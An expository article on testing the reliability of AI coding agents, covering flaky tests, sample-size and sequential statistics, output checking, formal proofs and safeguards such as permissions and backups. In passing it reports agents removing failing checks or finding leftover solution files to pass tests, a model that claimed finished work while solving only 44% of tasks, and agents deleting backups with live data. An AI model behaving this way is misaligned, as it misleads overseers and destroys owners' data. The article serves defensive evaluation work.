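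Suppose the server's owner tests a saved clean-up script on a copy of the temporary folder, and every needed file survives. If the script is deterministic, that one run shows what it will do to that folder whenever the machine is in the same state. If a coding agent does the job on the same copy and every needed file survives, the owner has seen only one of the many scripts the agent might have written, and an agent that damages this folder in half of its runs would still have a 50% chance of passing the test.

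Passing tests don't show that an ordinary program works on untried inputs. The saved script could pass on a thousand folders and still fail on the first one that contains a junction. A generator that passes a test may also fail on another run with the same input.

Ordinary programs aren't perfectly repeatable either, because a result may depend on network speed or on which of two parts finishes first. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

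### Flaky tests and the trouble with retrying

Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. An average project had about 1,000 tests and could be released only if all of them passed, so around 15 were likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the latest change. Engineers got used to dismissing failures and sometimes dismissed real ones.

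Other counts are lower. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites studies that found 0.5% to 1% of tests to be flaky, and a later Google post counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a single week, less than 2% of the total. Part of the gap probably comes from how long people observed the tests, since a test that fails once in a thousand runs looks stable until it has been run many times.

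Even a small share of flaky tests causes a lot of work. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) cites a study of open-source projects in which flaky tests accounted for 13% of failed builds. Flaky tests also tend to fail together. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) examined 810 of them in *Systemic Flakiness* and found that 75% belonged to such clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests each.

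The usual remedy for a flaky test is to rerun it. At Google, engineers could mark a test as flaky, and the system would then report a failure only after three failures in a row. This is sensible if the fault lies in the test or the network, because retrying removes noise from the measurement. But retrying can also hide a bug in the program. A bug that shows up in one run out of five will appear three times in a row only once in 125 attempts. Replying to readers' comments on the post, Google (2016) acknowledged that it kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests were hiding real bugs.

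Much of the variation in a generator's test results comes from the generator itself, which is what the developer wants to measure. If a developer allows an agent three attempts at a test and records a pass when any of them succeeds, an agent that fails half its runs will pass 87.5% of the time, and one that fails 10% of its runs will pass 99.9% of the time. This measure is called pass@3. When every run acts on a real disk, a successful second attempt doesn't restore a file that the first one deleted, so the disk's owner needs pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

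A developer who reruns a failed test of an agent should still count the failure. It is fair to exclude some failures, such as a run that never started because the provider's servers were down. The developer should list these exceptions before testing, because it is tempting afterwards to blame the servers for any awkward result.

### Planning the test

A developer who wants to offer the clean-up agent to other people needs to know whether it is good enough. They make most of the important decisions before the first run.

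The developer first defines failure, which Pan and colleagues want to include unacceptable behaviour during a run, such as unauthorized actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong results. For the clean-up agent, deleting a needed file would be a severe failure, reading files outside the folder a moderate one and leaving some trash behind a minor one. Each level needs its own rate, because a combined figure would mostly reflect the minor failures. If the agent is unsure about a file and stops to ask a person, Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour. The developer should still record how often the agent asks, since one that asks about every file isn't much use, even though it avoids wrong deletions.

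Next, the developer fixes the configuration, meaning the model, harness, request, permissions and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all relevant settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities. Comparing the results of a small trial with published scores may reveal that a provider is serving the model in a degraded state.

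The developer also has to choose the tasks and the number of repeats. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a particular test from its likely performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is always less certain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. A developer can estimate it better by spreading the available runs over as many folders as possible, for the same reason that 300 runs on three folders were worth so little.

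Repeating a test adds more when results vary between runs of the same question than when they vary from question to question. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. The models were more consistent on each individual table question than on each argument question, but their results varied more across the table questions. Repeats would therefore add relatively little when testing on the tables and more when testing on the arguments. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can run most folders once and a few of them many times.

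### Setting the pass mark in advance

Jarmak describes how easily a single run can mislead. When two configurations of a coding agent were compared on one run each, one led by 0.054, helped by a lead of 0.300 on a single task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times on the same five tasks. The overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the lead on the single task, which had come from one unusually low score, disappeared. Jarmak also cites an older experiment in which researchers compared identical systems using one score for each, and up to 26% of the differences looked statistically significant.

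For this reason Jarmak wants testers to set their decision rule before they know the result. The International Network document likewise treats preregistration, in which researchers agree on methods and aims before collecting data, as best practice. Without a rule, a developer can retry whole tests just as Google's engineers retried single ones. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. If the developer changes nothing and repeats this 300-run test until the agent passes, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

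During the test, the developer keeps the full record of every run and judges the agent by what it did, regardless of what it reports. Jarmak reports figures from 1,750 runs by four models, in which one model handed in finished work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks. A correct result can also hide bad behaviour. The International Network says models have passed tests by removing the checks that failed or finding solution files left in the test environment. It advises testers to read the transcripts, especially those of failed or odd-looking runs. For the clean-up agent, the record of commands would show things that comparing the disk before and after the run can't, such as a deletion that the operating system refused.

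### Detecting a change from 0.2% to 0.4%

Any change to the configuration calls for a new test of whatever it might affect. Suppose the developer switches to a new model and wants to know whether the agent's failure rate has doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. A test can go wrong by showing a difference that doesn't exist, or by missing one that does. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of the first error (the significance level) and a 20% chance of the second, which they describe as 80% power. Each version then needs about

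n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.004, n is about 11,700.

The required number of runs is so large because failures provide almost all the information, and they are rare. In 11,700 runs each, the old version would fail about 23 times and the new one about 47 times. Chance alone typically moves the first count by about 5 and the second by about 7, so a much smaller test could not reliably distinguish the two versions. Detecting a doubling takes more runs when failures are rarer.

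| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 118,000 |

The owner would need 32 years to test each version at one run a night. A developer using copied folders could finish in days, but could hardly repeat that after every small edit to the standing instructions. So most changes will be released without anyone knowing whether they doubled the rate of a rare failure.

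Jarmak recommends running the old and new versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, which removes some of the noise if certain folders are harder than others. The developer can also test on folders chosen to be dangerous. If the old version fails on 2% of those and the new one on 4%, about a tenth as many runs will reveal the difference. This test covers only dangerous folders, so the new model could still have become worse on other kinds.

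### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A developer who only wants to decide whether an agent is acceptable needs fewer runs. For example, the developer might accept a failure rate of 0.2%, reject a rate of 1%, and tolerate a 5% chance of error in either direction.

The rule of three suggests accepting an agent if it completes 299 runs without a failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass this test only 5% of the time, but a good agent with a 0.2% failure rate would fail it 45% of the time. To keep the chances of accepting the first agent and rejecting the second both below 5%, a test of fixed length needs about 910 runs and has to allow up to four failures.

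A sequential test can usually stop sooner, because the developer checks the evidence after every run. The standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the bad rate than the good one. A clean run is slightly less likely at 1% than at 0.2%, so it changes the score by

ln(0.99 / 0.998) = −0.00805

A failure is five times as likely at a 1% failure rate as at 0.2%, so each one adds ln 5, or 1.609, to the score. The developer accepts the agent if the score falls to ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.944, and rejects it if the score rises to +2.944.

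With no failures, the score reaches the lower limit after 366 runs (2.944 / 0.00805). Each failure offsets about 200 successful runs (1.609 / 0.00805).

| Failures so far | Accept after this many runs in total | Reject if they all occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 366 | – |
| 1 | 567 | – |
| 2 | 768 | 36 runs |
| 3 | 969 | 237 runs |
| 4 | 1,170 | 438 runs |

The test would take about 550 runs on average for a good agent and about 330 for a bad one. Checking the results after every run doesn't make errors more likely, because Wald's limits already account for repeated checks. In an ordinary fixed-length test, a developer who checks early and stops when the results look favorable is more likely to reach a wrong conclusion.

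Acceptance shows only that the results fit a failure rate of 0.2% much better than 1%. The test would accept an agent with a rate of 0.5% about half the time, and after 366 clean runs the 95% upper bound is still 0.8%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and 366 runs on three folders would not meet that requirement. The owner's twenty clean nights are about a twentieth of the number needed to accept the agent.

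### Do more accurate agents become more reliable?

An acceptance test measures one failure rate under one set of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability more broadly, with twelve metrics grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline customer service tasks. The team left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

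Over repeated runs of a task, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but take them in different orders. The order could matter a great deal for the clean-up agent, because listing files after deleting them does not protect them.

To measure robustness, the team reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data they returned. The score is the agent's accuracy under these disturbances divided by its ordinary accuracy. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. Rewording requests without changing their meaning caused more errors, though the newest models did somewhat better. Tidying the wording of a request that has worked for months may therefore be a bigger change than it seems.

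Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was. Stated confidence matched the actual success rate much better in recent models than in older ones. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them matches perfectly, even though its stated confidence can't be used to identify the failures. The ability to separate successes from failures improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models.

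The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Recent models broke the rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. Different patterns of violations can produce the same score. An agent with a minor violation in 4% of its tasks and an agent with a severe one in 1% both score 0.99, though most owners would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that good averages on other measures can't make up for a rare disaster.

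Their overall reliability score is the average of the other three groups. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose much less than accuracy did, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The scoring method may explain some of this difference. It excludes safety, where models clearly improved. Most models were already near the maximum for coping with failing tools, so those scores had little room to rise, and consistency scores can fall as models improve. The results still show that higher accuracy doesn't automatically improve reliability.

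Five runs of each of 26 tasks can show little about very rare failures. Even if all 130 runs were clean and independent, they would not rule out a failure rate of 2.3%. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge violations.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work but unacceptable when it runs unattended on a server overnight.

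### Methods from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have long experience with machines that fail at random. Pan and colleagues, who come from that field, think most of its methods carry over to AI systems and that an engineer can begin without new statistics. However, the meaning of some basic terms has to change, above all stress, repair and exposure.

| Method | Purpose | What changes for an AI agent |
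|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | List how each part can fail, why, and with what result | Failures also arise in memory, permissions and handoffs between agents |
| Accelerated testing | Make failures appear sooner under harsh conditions | Stress means reworded requests, faulty tools or misleading content |
| Reliability growth models | Track whether repairs lower the failure rate | A repair may be retraining, a new policy or a tighter permission |
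| Recurrent-event models | Estimate how often failures recur | Exposure may be task-hours or tool calls |
| Change detection | Notice when performance drifts | Successive results depend on one another |
| Reliability case | Set out in writing why a system is dependable enough | The evidence expires when the model, data or tools change |

Retraining, the new kind of repair, is the hardest to fit into the old methods because fixing one mistake can affect everything else the model does, whereas replacing a worn part in a machine usually leaves the other parts unchanged. The developer therefore has to compare failure rates before and after retraining rather than assume an improvement. Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves, treating every change the system keeps as a repair with its own version number and a new independent test.

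Pan and colleagues use data on self-driving cars to show why exposure matters. From December 2017 to November 2019, four companies testing cars in California reported 479 disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars drove much farther, so they had only 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox's. Public collections of AI incidents lack any such measure of exposure, so Pan and colleagues use them only to study causes.

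The same data show how clustering can create an apparent improvement. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, and a standard calculation that treats disengagements as independent made this decline look almost statistically significant. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After correcting for that, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the decline from zero and concluded that monitoring should continue. The declines at Cruise (about 7% a month) and Pony AI (about 14%) were still distinguishable from zero after the correction. Someone who counts an agent's bad nights could be misled in the same way if a fault at the provider causes several of them in one week.

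Applying these models to agents requires a log of each failure, along with the number of tool calls or hours of work, the versions in use and the permissions. Pan and colleagues know of no public field record of this kind for agents. They consider it sound practice to limit what an agent can do, but most of the studies they draw on use simulated tasks or artificial faults, so in their view nobody has yet measured how such limits affect real failure rates.

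### Official guidance and published results

Government guidance on testing AI is recent and mostly provisional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft of voluntary practices for language models and agents in January 2026. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a more general framework that testers can adapt to many kinds of AI, including agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the newest draft for comment in November. That draft covers uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

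The International Network's document is the most specific about repeated runs. It tells testers to run each item several times, to calculate in advance how many items they need, and to report results with standard errors or confidence intervals. It gives no minimum number of runs and leaves testers to balance precision against their budget. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages.

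The document does not formally cover agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It also leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test of how often an agent deletes a needed file is therefore excluded for both reasons. The members are aware of the gap. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they discussed unsolved problems in evaluating agents when they met in Seoul.

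Readers of a laboratory's published results can apply the same standards. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of runs. That figure would rule out only rates above 14% if it came from 20 independent runs, but would rule out rates above 0.03% if it came from 10,000. Readers also need to know how many different tasks the runs covered.

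## Can checking each output make the generator's record unimportant?

Checking each output can make the generator's record unimportant, but only for failures that the check reliably catches. If the server's owner had a check that stopped every bad clean-up script before it ran, the only harm from a bad script would be a missed night of cleaning. It would hardly matter whether the agent wrote one bad script a year or one a week. Real checks let some bad scripts through, so the remaining risk depends on the agent as well as the check.

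Suppose that on 0.2% of nights the agent writes a script that would delete a needed file. The rate at which the owner loses files is 0.2% times the share of those scripts that the check misses.

| Share of bad scripts the check misses | Nights with a loss | Chance of a loss within 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 0.2% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.12% | 70% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 18% |

The share of faulty scripts that a check misses can depend on the kinds of mistakes in them. A developer who tests it on familiar mistakes, such as a missing age limit, may find that it misses only 10% of them. But an agent that fails one night in 500 may fail mostly in unfamiliar ways, and the check could miss 60% of those failures.

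Measuring how well a check works is much quicker than measuring an agent's failure rate, because the owner doesn't have to wait for failures. The owner can write 30 bad scripts and count how many the check stops. If it stops all 30, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad scripts it misses is 9.5%. The twenty clean nights put the agent's failure rate below 13.9%, and multiplying the two bounds puts the rate of losses below about 1.3%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in this figure is only 90%. The calculation also assumes that the 30 scripts resemble the bad ones the agent would write.

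Checks also reject some good scripts. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of them, the owner can expect about ten false alarms and fewer than two real ones in a thousand nights, and may start to override the check. Letting the agent try again after each rejection gives bad scripts more chances to pass. If every script it writes for a folder is bad, a check that misses 10% of bad scripts has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

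### Compilers, proofs and aircraft

Compiler engineers worked out the idea of checking each output in the 1990s. Proving that a compiler always translates correctly is very hard, and every change to the compiler means redoing the proof. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking each translation instead. After every run of the compiler, an analyser compares the original program with the translated one and produces either a proof that they match or a case in which they behave differently. A much simpler program then checks the proof. People have to trust only that program, however complicated the compiler and the analyser are.

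*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies similar reasoning to programs from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the parts of memory a program may read. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof once, before running the program for the first time. Necula considered a signature from a trusted sender weak protection, because trusted people and their compilers make mistakes. With a proof, the sender's reputation doesn't matter. If somebody tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

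Translation validation needs two programs with exact meanings, and a request in English is not exact. It therefore suits a language model best when the model translates or speeds up existing code, because the old program defines what the new one should do. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, names existing validators such as Alive2 as a way to check such translations. Necula's method needs only a policy, so it works even when the request is inexact. The server's owner could write a single policy that forbids every script from touching anything outside the temporary folder.

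Aviation standards set out a similar choice between checking a tool's output and qualifying the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from an industry group, says that a tool needs formal qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Aircraft projects typically use unqualified compilers because they test the compiled software anyway. But a tool that turns diagrams into code for the most critical systems must meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews that code against the diagrams.

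The same rule covers checking tools, since a faulty one can overlook an error. Most of them have to meet 14 objectives unless someone independently verifies their results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts these standards as one way to comply with its rules but does not require them, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). When a company reuses software approved under older standards, the FAA also wants it to examine the software's service history for safety problems. This history supplements the original verification.

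By this standard, a coding agent could stay unqualified as long as somebody verified everything it wrote, but it is hard to find a good enough way to verify the code.

### Tests, static analysis and run-time checks

Tests can miss any fault that their chosen inputs do not trigger. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, studied this on the 500 Python issues of SWE-Bench-Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote changes that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Other language models then looked for inputs on which each passing change behaved differently from the programmers' own fix. They found such inputs for almost a third of the passing changes, which left 58.2% of the issues with a change that passed the tests and showed no difference. Some of the differences may be harmless, because a short bug report often allows more than one reasonable fix.

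Static analysis examines a program's text without running it and warns about suspicious patterns. It covers code that no test reaches, but it can't confirm that a warning points to a real fault, and it misses faults that match none of its patterns. Run-time checks look for faults while the program runs. For C++, programmers can build a program with sanitizers, extra instructions that report an error when the program reads outside its memory or a number grows too large for its storage. Almost every report points to a real fault, but sanitizers can't detect faults in code that the test inputs never execute.

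A bounded model checker goes further and mathematically examines all possible inputs, though it follows each loop for only a limited number of repetitions. *The Illusion of Safety*, the July 2026 study of C++ code, applied all these checks to 8,918 programs. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B each wrote three programs for each of 851 competition problems, and removing unusable answers left 7,223 programs. The other 1,695 were accepted human solutions to the same problems.

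| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (cppcheck) | 38.3% | 45.1% |
| Static analysis (clang-tidy) | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checker, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The sanitizers found confirmed faults 3.6 times as often in the AI code as in the human code. After adjusting for the number of tests each program passed and for differences between problems, the odds of such a fault were still about twice as high for AI code. A company that used only static analysis would have concluded that the AI code was at least as safe as the human code.

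Passing the tests did not rule out these faults. Of the 764 AI programs that passed every test, 14 (1.8%) triggered a sanitizer on the same test inputs, as did 27 of 748 human programs (3.6%). These rates are not a fair comparison, because only 19% of AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of human ones, and the AI programs that passed were probably solving easier problems.

The sanitizers flagged 657 of the 4,962 programs they could run. Of the 4,305 they did not flag, the model checker flagged 1,160. Many of those programs would never fail in practice, because the checker also tries inputs that the problem rules out. In one program, it found an error that occurs only if the user enters the most negative number the computer can store. That input can't occur in the competition, but the error would matter in a program that accepts input from strangers.

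The model checker also approved 99 programs in which the sanitizers had found a fault. One of them counts the passes of a loop, and the counter overflows after about two billion passes, but the checker had followed the loop for only ten. It reached no verdict on 60% of all the programs, mostly because it ran out of time or could not read the code. So one check can miss faults that another catches, and a careful developer would use several.

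Across three runs of each model, the share of programs flagged by the sanitizers varied by 0.7 percentage points for Gemma, 1.8 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. These rates were stable, but that does not show that the same flaws came back. With about 700 programs per run and a true rate of 9%, chance alone would typically produce a spread of almost two points, even if the flaws occurred in different tasks each time. A company can use a stable rate to decide how much checking a model needs, but not to tell which programs are flawed.

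All three models are small by late 2026 standards, and competition programs are short, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The disagreement between checks probably carries over better, because it comes largely from how the checks work.

### Proof against a specification

A full formal proof covers every input and every repetition of a loop. Somebody writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small proof checker verifies each step. An AI system can produce the proof by any method, however unreliable, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

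The obstacle used to be the work of writing proofs, which experts had to do by hand. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the specifications in the language Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, which automates much of the proof. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that ordinary coding agents could write whole proofs and outperform specialised proof systems. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), automated agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

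Some kinds of program remain harder to verify. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on C functions. About 31% of the results passed the verifier, but only about 12% did when the function contained loops or ran several tasks at once.

For many everyday changes, writing the proof is no longer the main difficulty. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, it produced a change that passed the tests and had a valid proof for about 94% of the 500 issues. When the model had to write the specification too, it did no better than with no specification at all. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The most common flaw was that they covered only part of the required behaviour, so a wrong program could satisfy them.

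These proofs also cover only a version of each change written in the verifier's own language, not the Python code that would run. Language models judged whether the two matched, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment is not a proof.

A specification can be too weak to be useful. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a program can pass verification against an empty requirement. For example, a clean-up script that does nothing satisfies the rule "never delete a file less than 30 days old", and so does one that deletes a two-month-old payroll spreadsheet. The owner wants a script that never deletes a file somebody needs, but the disk holds no record of who needs what, so nobody can write that rule in mathematical form.

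People also make mistakes in specifications. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* uses years of students' attempts to express simple rules in Alloy, a specification language. In an exercise with 15 rules about university courses, students wrote an average of 137 different wrong versions per rule. For "Only students can be enrolled in courses", the most common wrong answer banned all professors from enrolling, although a professor can also be a student. Test cases that GPT-5 generated from the English rules exposed many of the errors, so tests remain useful for checking the specification itself.

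An AI-written compression program shows how much a proof can achieve. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by the chief architect of Lean, describes how Claude rewrote the widely used zlib library in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. That theorem would also hold for a program that never compresses anything, but the new version also passed the existing library's tests.

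A programmer then tried to break it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent tested the code on 105 million inputs, many of them malformed, over about 19 hours. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code. But a 156-byte file could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's supporting software, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

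### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many coding agents write their own tests, and developers often ask a second copy of the model to review the first one's work. If the generator misunderstood the task, the checker may misunderstand it in the same way.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five of the smaller current models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty solutions to programming exercises, placed one in the conversation as if the model had just written it, and asked the model for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests that the same models wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

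The models wrote about as many tests whether or not they had seen the code. The tests they wrote after seeing it were often more likely to reach the faulty behaviour, but expected the wrong answer. In further experiments, telling a model to reason step by step or to double-check its tests did not offset the effect of having seen the code. The team chose faults that are hard to detect, so tests would catch more of the mistakes in ordinary code. If those percentages applied to the owner's agent, tests written after the script would reduce the rate of losses from 0.2% to 0.17%, and tests written independently of it would reduce the rate to 0.15%.

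Generating several programs and comparing them has a similar weakness. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) treats disagreement between a model's programs as a sign of error. Across 16 models, this revealed about two-thirds of the errors. It missed the rest because the programs agreed but were wrong. Voting among the programs removes mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but not a mistake that it makes every time.

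An owner can make the checker more independent by having it write tests without seeing the code, or by using a model from another company, though different models also share some mistakes. An ordinary program that compares the list of deleted files with a fixed rule avoids the shared misunderstanding, provided the model that wrote the code did not also write the rule.

### Human programmers are inconsistent too

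People also write different code on different days, so it may seem unfair to demand all this of a machine. Human programmers wrote some of the faulty programs in the C++ study, and students wrote all the wrong versions of the university rules. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* cites Heartbleed, a human programmer's error in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed private data of millions of users.

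But well-run companies review and test even their best engineers' code, and they keep backups. A good record may earn a programmer a quicker review or more access, but it rarely exempts important code from checking. The comparison with people is therefore a reason to treat an agent's code at least as carefully as a colleague's.

Agents also produce far more code than the usual review process can handle. The same essay says a group of Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take one person about three months of full-time work. Reviewers who can't keep up have to skim or hand the work to another model, which may make the same mistakes as the generator.

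People's mistakes also vary more than those of copies of the same model. If a thousand companies each employ their own administrator, one administrator's odd idea about temporary files damages one company's server. If all thousand use the same agent, a software update that starts storing important data in the temporary folder could lead the agent to delete that data on many servers in the same week. People can share mistakes too, as many students did about professors, but a company can reduce that risk by asking a second person with a different background, which a second copy of the model would not have.

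### When commands execute at once

An agent that runs its commands immediately leaves no time for a person to read them. The harness can still check each command automatically, because it receives the command before the computer runs it. It can compare a deletion with a list of permitted folders in a fraction of a second. This check helps less when the command is "run cleanup.sh", because any dangerous commands are inside the script.

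The owner can instead limit what a bad script can do. The agent would write bad scripts just as often, but they would do less damage.

Restricting the agent's permissions is the most direct way. If the owner runs it under an account that can change nothing outside the temporary folder, no script it writes can wipe the rest of the disk, unless the operating system has a flaw. The spreadsheet inside the folder is harder to protect. Linux can be set to let each user delete only their own files in a shared folder, but then the agent could not remove other people's old temporary files, which is its job. A narrower solution is to make the agent delete files through a small program that refuses any file of the wrong type or age. Some rubbish then stays on the disk, and somebody has to keep the list of types up to date. People under time pressure also tend to grant exceptions and forget to withdraw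 them.

The owner can also run each script on a copy of the folder first and have an ordinary program inspect the result. That program might block the real run if the script deleted a spreadsheet or more than a thousand files. The same script has to be used for the real run, because a newly generated one may behave differently from the one tested. Files can also change between the trial and the real run, and a request to another company's server takes effect even during a trial unless something blocks it. Trials take extra time and disk space, and a realistic copy of a large live system can be expensive to maintain.

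Making deletions reversible needs less foresight. The deletion program could move files to a holding folder that the agent can't change, and erase them after 30 days. An owner who notices a missing spreadsheet within that time can move it back. This delays freeing the disk space, though. If the agent removes 2 GB a night, the holding folder will grow to about 60 GB and stay there. Files that people need only once a year may also be erased before anyone misses them.

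Backups protect against failures that other safeguards miss, provided the agent can't reach them. They should be on a separate system, with a password or key that the agent never handles. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the agents deleted backups along with the live data. The owner pays for the extra storage, has to protect a second copy of confidential files, and still loses whatever changed since the last backup. Backups also can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again.

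Suppose permanently losing a needed file costs its owner $10,000, and restoring it from a backup costs $50 in labor. An agent that loses such a file on 0.2% of nights would cause two losses in a thousand nights, on average. Those losses would cost $20,000 without a backup and about $300 with one that works 99% of the time. To get the same reduction without a backup, the developer would have to lower the agent's failure rate from one night in 500 to about one in 33,000. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 100,000 runs without a failure, while demonstrating that the backup works 99% of the time would take about 300 successful test restores.
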